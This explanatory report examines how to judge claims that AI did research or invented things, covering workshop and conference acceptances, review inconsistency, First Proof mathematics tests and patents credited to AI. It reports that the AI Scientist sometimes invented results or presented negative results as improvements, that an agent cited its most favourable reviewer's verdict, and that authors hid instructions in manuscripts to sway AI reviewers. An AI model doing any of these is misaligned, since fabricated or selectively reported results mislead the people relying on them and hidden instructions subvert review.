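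One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, and its average of 6.33 was above the average acceptance threshold. The other two fell short. According to *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), the journal paper about the project, the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the top-scoring paper if the team had not withdrawn it. However, they never made a formal decision. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers skipped the final stage of review, where they could in theory have rejected the paper.

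If three ordinary submissions to the workshop each had a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³), and about two would be accepted on average. The AI Scientist had one of three accepted, which is slightly worse than that average, even though people had picked its best work. With only three papers, the shortfall could easily be bad luck, since three ordinary submissions would have at most one acceptance about 22% of the time.

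### What the reviewers missed

The successful paper tested a way to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. The AI Scientist added a training penalty for large changes in the network's internal representation from one step to the next, then tried the network on made-up arithmetic expressions. The penalty didn't help and sometimes made training worse, so the paper fit a workshop on negative results.

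The team examined the code and found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%. A test is supposed to show how a network handles examples it has not seen, so this much overlap could make the results unreliable. The team also found the paper's description of the penalty misleading. A reader might think the penalty applied to the network's "hidden states", its running memory of the input, when it applied to the representations of the input symbols.

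Two of the three reviewers let the team publish their reviews. Neither review mentions the overlap. The more favourable one, which gave the paper a 7, describes the penalty as applying to the hidden state. The reviewer apparently believed the manuscript, as reviewers normally have to. The other reviewer gave the paper a 6 but reported a confidence level of only 2, a rating that warns the organisers that the reviewer may well have misunderstood the main points.

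The developers judged the work more harshly than the workshop did, considering the paper a borderline accept for a workshop and concluding that none of the three papers met the standard of ICLR's main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions that year. The supplement to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* advises readers not to take the system's findings at face value and to treat its papers as hints of ideas worth following up. It also reports that the system sometimes invented results or described a negative result as an improvement.

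### What *Nature* accepted

On 25 March 2026, *Nature* published the paper by Lu and colleagues, which people wrote about the AI Scientist and *Nature*'s referees reviewed. Sakana AI announced this together with the earlier workshop result, and the two are easy to confuse. The workshop's reviewers had judged a short paper about neural networks that the AI Scientist itself wrote.

*Nature*'s decision is evidence that the referees found the system and the evaluation of it worth publishing, but it doesn't make the AI-written paper any better. The supplement prints all three workshop submissions only as examples of what the system produced, so it would be wrong to claim that AI had written a paper good enough for *Nature*.

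### Zochi's help from people

Intology, the developer of a second system, Zochi, reported that the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) had accepted a paper Zochi produced for its main proceedings. The main proceedings of a leading conference have a much higher standard for acceptance than a workshop.

More people were involved, however. Kirgis and colleagues say in one place that humans only prepared the manuscript, but in their more detailed summary the human role also included internal review and the rebuttal. In a rebuttal, authors respond to the reviewers' criticisms. A good one can persuade reviewers to accept a borderline paper, and writing it requires understanding both the research and the objections. The AI Scientist's workshop had no rebuttal stage, so nobody tested whether that system could defend its work.

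An outsider can't tell from an ACL acceptance how much of the paper's success came from Zochi's research and how much from the people who presented and defended it. Intology could have helped by publishing Zochi's first draft next to the submitted version and identifying who wrote each part of the rebuttal.

The venue can matter as much as the amount of help. According to Sakana AI, another group got partly AI-written papers into ICLR's 2025 "Tiny Papers" track even though the reviewers on average recommended rejection. That track aims to be inclusive. All three groups could truthfully say that their AI-assisted work had passed peer review.

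### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS has measured how much its own decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 and again in 2021, the organisers gave about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked independently. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) analyse the first experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

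| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About 50% | 50.6% |
| Share of rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if NeurIPS had repeated the process with different reviewers. The two committees did better than chance. They disagreed on 23% of the papers in 2021, whereas random decisions at that year's acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on 35%. Many of the split decisions were also close, and the disagreement rate falls to 16% if near misses count as agreement. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite conclusions.

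Cortes and Lawrence trace much of the inconsistency to personal opinion. Their model divides each score into three parts:

*score = quality that reviewers agree on + how generous the reviewer is + the reviewer's own opinion of the paper*

In 2014, opinions that reviewers shared accounted for 1.28 of the variance in review scores, differences in how harsh or generous reviewers were for 0.24, and opinions that other reviewers didn't share for 1.27. Once the organisers had corrected for harsh and generous reviewers, the unshared opinions made up half of the remaining variance (1.27 out of 2.55).

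Some of this disagreement is healthy, because researchers differ about what is interesting, and a single shared view could shut out unusual work. But it is a problem for anyone using one acceptance as a measurement. Cortes and Lawrence also followed the 2014 papers for seven years. Scores had no significant correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but had some among rejected papers. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. A rejection may therefore be somewhat better evidence about an AI system than an acceptance.

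### Trying until something passes

A developer can exploit this randomness without breaking any rules by submitting more often. If a weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance per try, five independent tries give it a 67% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.8^5). Tries with the same paper aren't fully independent, because a flaw that one committee notices may be obvious to the next. An AI system can avoid this by writing different papers. Twenty papers with a 5% chance each have about a 64% chance of producing at least one acceptance, if the outcomes are independent.

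Hidden tries also make an acceptance less informative. Suppose a good paper has a 60% chance of acceptance and a weak one 20%. After one try, an acceptance is three times as likely for a good paper as for a weak one. After five tries, the chances of at least one acceptance are 99% and 67%, so an acceptance is only about one and a half times as likely for a good paper. Somebody who hears only about the acceptance can't tell which ratio applies.

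Kirgis and colleagues argue against using blind review as a test of AI. They point out that people have always been able to resubmit their papers, but writing each one used to take months. Generating a paper now takes little effort, so a developer can submit many, announce the ones that pass and never mention the rest.

### First Proof's expert referees

First Proof, which tests AI on unpublished research mathematics, runs the AI systems itself so that no attempts are hidden. In its second round, in June 2026, each of the four systems got the problems once, had 24 hours and received no further human input (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Expert referees passed at least one AI answer for seven of the ten problems. First Proof then published the answers, the referees' reports, the costs and the systems' logs, including those for the failures.

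The referees also knew much more about each problem than a typical conference reviewer. The mathematicians who supplied the problems suggested referees from their own fields, and the referees met at Harvard for two days. Two or three referees read each answer and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass.

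Through this close reading, the referees caught errors that a hurried reviewer might have missed. For a problem in geometry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem from an earlier paper and easily derived the answer from it, but all three referees noticed that the earlier paper contained no such theorem. ProofCouncil, a system from a team at ETH Zürich and Aarhus University, solved a problem about random processes using a different approach from the human solution, and all three referees rated its solution essentially flawless.

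An answer could pass even if a journal would have rejected it. The organisers told referees to give any comprehensible, correct solution at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. Parts of one passing answer from ProofCouncil followed, line by line, a published paper by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. The answer also reused his labels and did not cite him. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that a journal would probably have rejected a human author immediately for this. The figure of seven out of ten therefore measures correct mathematics, and it combines the best results of four systems.

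Even these referees didn't always agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reused their reports to test software that looks for errors in proofs. After the researchers dropped all the answers from one error-prone system and any others on which the referees disagreed, 16 of about 30 were left. Some disagreements were mild. For example, one referee called ProofCouncil's answer to the first problem flawless, while another wanted small changes to the writing.

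### The third round and its penalties

First Proof changed the scoring for its third round in October. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution (credit to earlier work). A wrong answer could lose points, while a blank one scored zero. If, for instance, a correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost one, answering would raise a system's expected score only if it had a better than 50% chance of being right. Anthropic's entry, Siege, left some problems blank.

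The penalty addresses the burden that wrong submissions place on reviewers, which most venues ignore. A developer who submits a wrong proof to a journal loses almost nothing, but the referee may spend days checking it. Curl's maintainers had the same problem with false bug reports.

The results were better than in June. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had answered nine of the ten problems correctly and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven. For both ProofCouncil and OpenAI, this was two more than in the second round, and the cost had fallen:

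| | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of ProofCouncil's run | About $3,200 | $1,888 |
| Cost of OpenAI's run | $117 | $36 |
| Longest human solution allowed | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Penalty for wrong answers | No | Yes |

*From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Those changes also make it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better models. Writing and citations remained weak points. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's answers had negative average scores for exposition.

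First Proof needs new problems for each round because the test is no longer controlled once the solutions are published. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) later reported that a system called Ansatz had solved all ten problems from the second round. The developers had turned off its web access, but the human solutions had been public since June, and the score comes from the developers' own data. It may well be accurate, but it isn't comparable with a score from First Proof's referees.

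Anthropic and OpenAI have both given First Proof unrestricted donations and entered its tests. This is a conflict of interest, although the blind refereeing and published reports make it hard to favour a donor. A bigger limitation is that the test covers only one part of a mathematician's work, answering a good question after somebody has found it and confirmed that it has a fairly short answer. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

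### Papers that the original researchers rejected

Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work with what they call a shadow evaluation. They found two research teams with unpublished papers under review at NeurIPS, gave an AI agent each team's research question, and asked team members to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the teams' findings because they weren't public, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

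One question was how the personalities that language models adopt are organised and can be controlled. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for tables can handle. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for AI charges, separate computing credits and full internet access.

The graders rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agent had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help, and its literature reviews impressed the graders. Its first hypotheses also resembled the graders' own. But it abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests. In the paper on tables, it tried six hand-designed measures, found that none helped, and concluded that nothing inside the model could. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both papers also exceeded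 the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

More time or money probably would not have fixed this, since the agent finished both projects with more than half of its AI budget unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the result reflects what AI could do in mid-2026 with fairly general-purpose software around it.

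The main objection to this design is that the graders, who were also co-authors of the study, knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Bias probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the scores were low and the criticisms were specific, and Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews so that others can judge. It would help to give a human team the same question and the same six days, because nobody knows how many capable researchers would also have failed.

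The difference from First Proof probably comes more from the tasks than from the graders. A mathematician had already stated each First Proof problem precisely, whereas the agent in the shadow evaluations had to decide which experiments would settle a broad question and when a negative result was convincing. A developer who claims that its AI "does research" could mean either kind of task.

### Overloaded conferences

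Thirty experts could spend two days on 39 short proofs, but ordinary conferences receive too many submissions to give each one that much attention. NeurIPS received 1,678 papers in 2014, 9,122 in 2021 and more than 21,000 in 2025. ICLR received more than 19,000 for its 2026 meeting, which led to about 76,000 reviews. At four hours each, those reviews would take one person about 150 years of full-time work.

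In November 2025 Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had entirely written about 21% of the ICLR reviews but only about 1% of the manuscripts. If every paper had four reviews and the AI-written reviews were spread at random, about 61% of papers would have received at least one. Detection software makes mistakes, and a company that sells it benefits from high estimates, so the true share could be lower.

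Accepted papers also contain signs of hurried checking. In January 2026 GPTZero, another detection company, reported about a hundred invented citations in roughly fifty papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2025. The organisers replied that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate the rest of a paper. That is true, but looking up a reference takes only a minute or two, and reviewers who don't have time for that are unlikely to find an overlap between training and test data.

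Some authors have also hidden instructions in their manuscripts to influence AI reviewers.

The conferences have responded with new rules. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of AI, and threatened to reject papers for extensive undisclosed use. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) divided its 2026 reviewers into one group that could use AI in limited ways and another that could not use it at all. It then rejected almost 500 papers because people who had agreed to review without AI had used it.

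Those penalties may protect the quality of reviewing, but they make ICML's rejections harder to interpret. ICML rejected several hundred papers because of their authors' conduct as reviewers, not because of the research, which could have been excellent.

### When an AI writes the review

Lu and colleagues built an AI reviewer, the Automated Reviewer, to score the AI Scientist's papers in bulk. Sakana AI announced that the tool "matches human performance". The comparison uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of a reviewer's accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected ones. The Automated Reviewer scored 66% on ICLR papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one human committee's decisions predicted the other's with the same balanced accuracy.

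However, the Automated Reviewer and the human committees tended to make opposite errors. The human committees accepted 17% of the papers that the other committee had rejected, and rejected 52% of those it had accepted. The Automated Reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, and rejected 17% of those it had accepted. If 30 of 100 papers deserved acceptance, a human committee with these error rates would accept about 26 papers, of which 14 (55%) deserved it. The Automated Reviewer would accept about 61, of which 25 (41%) deserved it.

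A lenient reviewer can be useful for finding papers that deserve a second look. It is a poor choice for confirming that an AI system's work is good enough, because it passes so many papers that people turned down. (The two sets of papers came from different conferences, so the comparison is rough.)

This also affects one of the main findings in the *Nature* paper, that newer language models write better papers, because Lu and colleagues measured quality with the Automated Reviewer. The trend is plausible, but some of it could come from more persuasive writing. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites evidence that AI reviewers change their scores when only a paper's rhetoric changes. In another study it cites, AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers, but those papers were designed to fool AI reviewers, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary submissions.

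AI reviews can still be useful. In the shadow evaluations, the agent asked a separate AI reviewer to assess its drafts. Over about fifteen rounds, that reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. Since both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether the AI reviewer could distinguish good papers from bad ones or would have rejected any paper. An outside AI tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and the agent cited that verdict in its final reports even though its other AI reviewers were much more critical. A developer with several AI reviewers could deliberately cite the most favourable one in the same way.

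Agents4Science, a conference held in 2025, openly asked for papers with AI as the main author and used AI systems as reviewers. *Science or Slop?* (2026) counts 247 mainly AI-written submissions, 178 of them in computer and data science. Readers of those papers know how the conference chose them. At ICLR, an accepted paper's line on a CV doesn't show whether the paper convinced four people or got in with the help of two AI-written reviews.

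Conferences could publish, with each accepted paper, how many of its reviews came from people and whether anyone ran the code. AI reviewers may be most useful for the checks that people skip, such as looking up every reference or comparing the training data with the test data. If the workshop had asked for the files, a program could have found the 57% overlap in the AI Scientist's paper in seconds.

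## Patents on inventions credited to AI

In 2021 South Africa granted a patent that names an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of a food container and a flashing light. The patent offices of the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe refused applications for the same inventions. Neither outcome is much evidence of what DABUS can do. South Africa never examined whether the inventions were new, and the refusals were about who can legally be an inventor.

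A less famous US patent, granted in 2005 for an industrial controller, is better evidence that a computer can produce a patentable design, because an examiner judged that design. The application named three people as the inventors.

### What an examiner tests

A patent application describes an invention and ends with claims, which define what the owner could stop others from making or selling. The examiner compares the claims with earlier publications and products, and asks four main questions:

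- Had anybody already made the same thing public?
- Would the invention have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field?
- Does it have a practical use?
- Could a skilled person make and use it from the description?

Examiners rely on documents, so they can be wrong about whether an invention works. In 1928 the engineer Harold Black applied for a patent on negative feedback, which improves an amplifier by returning part of its output to the input. The US patent took more than nine years. Black recalled that the British office treated the application like one for a perpetual motion machine, although AT&T had 70 such amplifiers working.

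An examiner doesn't ask whether an invention will sell or how hard it was to find. Under US law, how someone made an invention can't count against it.

### DABUS in 18 jurisdictions

Stephen Thaler, a physicist and computer scientist, applied for UK patents on the two inventions in 2018. The container has a fractal wall, whose pits and bulges let several containers lock together and make them easier to grip. The light flashes about four times a second in a pattern meant to stand out from other lights. The Artificial Inventor Project, the group behind the legal campaign, lists filings in 18 jurisdictions. These were the main results by March 2026:

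| Place | Result | Did anyone rule on the inventions' merits? |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Granted in 2021 with DABUS as inventor | No |
| United States | Refused, with no further appeal since 2023 | No |
| United Kingdom | Refused in 2023, and again in 2025 with Thaler as inventor | Only in a preliminary examination |
| European Patent Office | Refused, most recently in February 2026 | No |
| Germany | Court accepted Thaler as inventor in 2024 | Not yet, the application is back with the patent office |
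| Switzerland | Court accepted Thaler as inventor in 2025 | Not in that ruling |

South Africa's patent office checks only the formalities of an application. The Artificial Inventor Project says inventorship is one of them, while Kangxin's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* says the office doesn't examine inventorship in applications of this type and calls the grant's significance "overblown". Both agree that nobody checked whether the inventions were new. In 2022 Germany registered a utility model, which protects an invention for less time than a patent, but Germany doesn't examine utility models for novelty either.

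The US patent office treated the DABUS applications as incomplete because they listed no human inventor. A federal appeals court agreed in 2022 that "individual" in the patent statute means a human being, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law*. Because the court was interpreting a statute, it would have had to reach the same result even if DABUS had made a major invention.

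The strongest evidence in DABUS's favour is a preliminary examination by the UK patent office. According to the Artificial Inventor Project, the office found both inventions new, non-obvious and useful before Thaler named DABUS as the inventor. If so, the examiner judged them without knowing that they supposedly came from a machine, which is a fair test. But this is the applicant's summary, and a favourable preliminary examination does not mean that the office granted a patent.

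A patent can't show who had the ideas. Thaler has said that he trained DABUS only in general knowledge, that he didn't build it to solve any particular problem, and that DABUS itself recognised the inventions as new and important. Patent offices have no procedure for testing such statements, for instance by running the system again.

### The European decision of February 2026

After the first European refusal, Thaler applied again for a patent on the container and named himself as the inventor. A board of appeal rejected this application on 5 February 2026. According to the European Patent Office's *Designation of inventor/DABUS* (2026), he had offered five versions of the inventor's details.

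The main version named Thaler as the inventor but added that DABUS had conceived the invention and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". The board found this contradictory. In two other versions he had "caused" DABUS to conceive the invention, which the board thought had much the same problem. Another used German wording that Germany's highest civil court had accepted, but Thaler had put it on a European form meant for applicants who are not the sole inventor. The board couldn't tell whether he was also naming the machine.

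The last version gave only Thaler's name. The board refused to consider it because he filed it in January 2026, after turning down two earlier invitations to submit a new version.

Thaler could probably have avoided the dispute by leaving DABUS out of the application. The board wrote that he could reasonably have filed a version with just his own name from the start. CMS's *DABUS at the European Patent Office* points out that the office doesn't check whether the named person devised the invention. He would still have faced the examiners' other objections, which they never decided, so the refusal doesn't imply that the container was otherwise patentable.

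The German and Swiss courts also require a human inventor, but they accept a smaller contribution from that person. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in June 2024 that a human contribution is enough if it significantly influenced the overall result, whatever its type or intensity. The court accepted a form saying that Thaler had induced DABUS to generate the invention, and treated the words about DABUS as legally irrelevant. In June 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court accepted Thaler as the inventor because he had at least helped to supply data and train DABUS, and had recognised that its output was a patentable invention.

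The Swiss reasoning is hard to reconcile with Thaler's statement to the European office that DABUS had recognised the novelty. He also objected to the German description when it was translated as saying he had "prompted" the system, telling R&D World that "DABUS is not a prompting system." The container's official origin therefore varies with what each country's law requires of an inventor. None of these versions is good evidence of how independently DABUS worked.

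### The controller patent of 2005

A controller adjusts a machine to close the gap between a desired value and the actual one, as cruise control adjusts a car's fuel to hold 65 miles per hour. A common type, the PID controller, adds three terms:

*adjustment = P × current gap + I × accumulated gap + D × rate of change of the gap*

Engineers use tuning rules to choose P, I and D for a particular machine. In 1995 Karl Åström and Tore Hägglund published rules that beat the widely used ones from 1942.

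Martin Keane, John Koza and Matthew Streeter used genetic programming, the evolutionary method behind Koza's "human-competitive" results, to look for an improvement on Åström and Hägglund's 1995 rules. They reported that an evolved controller outperformed those rules on the test systems Åström and Hägglund had used (Keane, Koza and Streeter, 2002). They applied for a US patent, *Apparatus for improved general-purpose PID and non-PID controllers*, on 12 July 2002 and received it on 25 January 2005 (Keane, Koza and Streeter, 2005).

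The patent covers an improved PID controller and three controllers with other structures. Keane and colleagues describe tests on Åström and Hägglund's 16 systems and 18 others. One formula for setting P includes the constant 0.001234000198, which few engineers would have chosen by hand. The performance figures come from the inventors, so the grant doesn't independently confirm them. However, an examiner did find the claimed designs new and non-obvious. No patent office has made that finding in granting a patent for a DABUS invention.

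The record lists three people as inventors and no software. Only the inventors' publications credit genetic programming, and without them the patent would look like any other human invention. Computerwoche's *Software that learns by doing* describes the design as "created entirely by GP" and says it took a month on a cluster of 1,000 Pentium computers. People still had to choose the problem and decide how the program would score candidate designs.

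Koza lists this patent beside two entries in his count of human-competitive results, one for the tuning rules and one for the other three controllers. Both entries are reasonable, but a reader could mistake them for two patents. Google Patents now lists the patent as expired for a fee-related reason, which usually means that the owner stopped paying to keep it, apparently because it was not worth the fees.

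### The US guidance and the incentive to misreport

The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) withdrew the approach in the office's 2024 guidance to examiners. Under the 2024 guidance, examiners used a test designed for joint human inventors to decide whether at least one person had made a significant contribution. At that time, the office accepted that an AI system might do things that would count as inventing if a person did them. Under the revised guidance, only people can be inventors, and AI systems are tools comparable to laboratory equipment, even when they "generate ideas".

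The remaining question is whether a person *conceived* the invention. Conception means forming in the mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention, so that building it takes only ordinary skill. A person can conceive an invention without building it. Rich and Borella (2025), two patent lawyers, argue that the law hasn't changed and that the patent office's new leadership simply wants examiners to be more favourable to granting patents.

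Suppose a chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain protein. If the chemist already had a structure in mind and used the model to check it, the chemist conceived the molecule. If the model proposed the structure, the chemist started with only a general goal, which isn't conception under the guidance. It is unclear whether fully understanding the structure after reading it is enough to count as conception. The Congressional Research Service notes that the new guidance is simpler than the old guidance but arguably less clear about cases where AI supplies the core idea.

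If no human conceived an invention, nobody can validly patent it. That gives applicants a strong reason to exaggerate their own part. The patent office presumes that the people named on the application are the inventors. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, predicted that applicants "will lie about who made AI-generated inventions", according to ETCentric's *Patent Office Updates Guidelines for Inventions Created by AI* (2025). He expects the office to let them, but he also expects the patents to face problems if their owners try to enforce them in court.

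Lemley's prediction is plausible but would be difficult to test, because a successful lie about the inventor leaves no trace in the record. Court cases would expose few of these lies. If applicants misreported the inventor of 1,000 inventions and 1% of the patents ended up in court, 990 would stay on the register as human work. Investors have reason to worry about the 10 that reach court. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that buyers should treat uncertain attribution as a separate risk when they price an AI-assisted invention.

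### The case for requiring a human inventor

The US rule has practical advantages. Examiners can apply one standard to everybody without reconstructing who thought of what during months of work with a chatbot. The named inventor signs an oath and can face consequences for a false one, whereas an AI system can't. Ownership normally starts with the inventor, and software can't own a patent or transfer it to a company.

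The Artificial Inventor Project replies that the owner of a machine should own what it invents, as the owner of a tree owns its fruit. It also argues that people who take credit for work they didn't do are being unfair to other inventors. The UK Supreme Court rejected the ownership argument because that principle of property law doesn't extend to intangible things such as inventions.

*AI-Generated Inventions*, a law review article, considers whether society needs patents on inventions made by a machine that invents at no cost. The machine needs no reward, so the usual argument that patents encourage invention is weak, although the machine's developers might need one. The article finds a better argument for patents in the cost of bringing inventions to market, since a company may not pay for drug trials if rivals can copy the drug.

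The article cites US government patents from before 1980. Companies had licensed fewer than 5% of the 28,000 patents that federal agencies held, compared with 25–30% of those where the government let a company keep the rights. (The comparison may be flattering, because companies probably kept the more promising inventions.)

A patent office could keep the human-only rule and still ask applicants how they used AI. The German ruling shows this can work, because the court let the note about DABUS stay on the form but gave it no legal effect. Applicants would still be reporting on themselves, but an honest answer would no longer put the patent at risk.

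### Drugs and laboratory methods

Who gets credit for an AI-assisted discovery in medicine can depend on the audience. In 2020 researchers at MIT used a neural network to search more than 100 million compounds and identified halicin, a potential diabetes drug, as an antibiotic. R&D World reports that the resulting intellectual property lists human scientists. Insilico Medicine's treatment for fibrosis, widely described as an "AI-discovered drug", reached a mid-stage clinical trial milestone in 2025. A trial is much better evidence that a drug works than a patent is, because an examiner can grant a patent without results from patients.

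Company announcements tend to credit the AI instead. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks described how GPT-5, connected to a robotic laboratory, ran more than 36,000 experiments on protein production and cut its cost by 40% from the previous benchmark. OpenAI's post made GPT-5 the subject of nearly every active verb, but Ginkgo's co-founder said that people had improved the ingredients and made judgments that the model couldn't.

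Nobody filed a patent on the cheaper method, so a patent search would miss this result. Had someone filed, an examiner might not have found the method new, because the laboratory that set the benchmark had already made the most important change of ingredient. The laboratory's head called the two recipes "broadly similar". GPT-5 had proposed the change before it saw the paper describing the benchmark. This independent rediscovery is interesting evidence of ability, but a rediscovery does not qualify for a patent.

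### The 107,279 "AI patents"

Patent offices worldwide granted 107,279 AI patents in 2025, up 83% in three years, according to IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026). This figure counts patents about AI technology, not inventions made by AI. It includes a chip for running neural networks even if engineers designed it entirely by hand, and would normally exclude a drug molecule designed by an AI system, because that patent is about chemistry.

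The count is also a poor guide to which companies have the best AI. Samsung filed 682 US applications for AI patents in 2025, OpenAI filed 27 and Anthropic seven. DeepSeek had no patents on its technology anywhere. Some companies prefer trade secrets, according to IFI CLAIMS, which sells patent data. A patent owner has to publish how the invention works and gets protection for a limited time, while a trade secret lasts until someone else discovers it. Secrecy is often the better choice for a training method that may be out of date in a year.

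US grants for AI patents fell by about 7% from 2023, although AI models improved greatly over the same period. Applications are an earlier sign of what companies are working on. US applications for patents on AI agents rose 40% in 2025, while grants in that category rose 14%.

### Old models and long queues

A US application commonly takes two years or more to become a patent. The controller application took 30 months. At that pace, a patent granted in December 2026 would come from an application filed around June 2024, nearly two years before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Even an accurate record of AI inventions would therefore cover the work of models several generations old.

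AI can lengthen the wait for a patent decision by making applications cheaper to write. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that, according to current and former lawyers at Google and Meta, experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted applications in blind tests. A well-written application doesn't necessarily describe a better invention, but an examiner still has to read it.

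Suppose an office has 600,000 applications waiting and decides 50,000 a month, so a new applicant waits a year. If filings rise from 50,000 a month to 60,000, the queue reaches 720,000 after another year and the wait exceeds 14 months. As with the CVE backlogs, the number of published entries may not change. If the office tells examiners to work faster, grants may rise because examiners have less time to find earlier publications that would rule out an application.

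Better AI could eventually make patents harder to get. *AI-Generated Inventions* discusses how inventing machines might change the test for obviousness, which depends on what a person with ordinary skill could have done. Once every engineer has a model that readily suggests a kind of design, an examiner could reasonably reject that design as obvious, even if the same design could have been patented in 2005.
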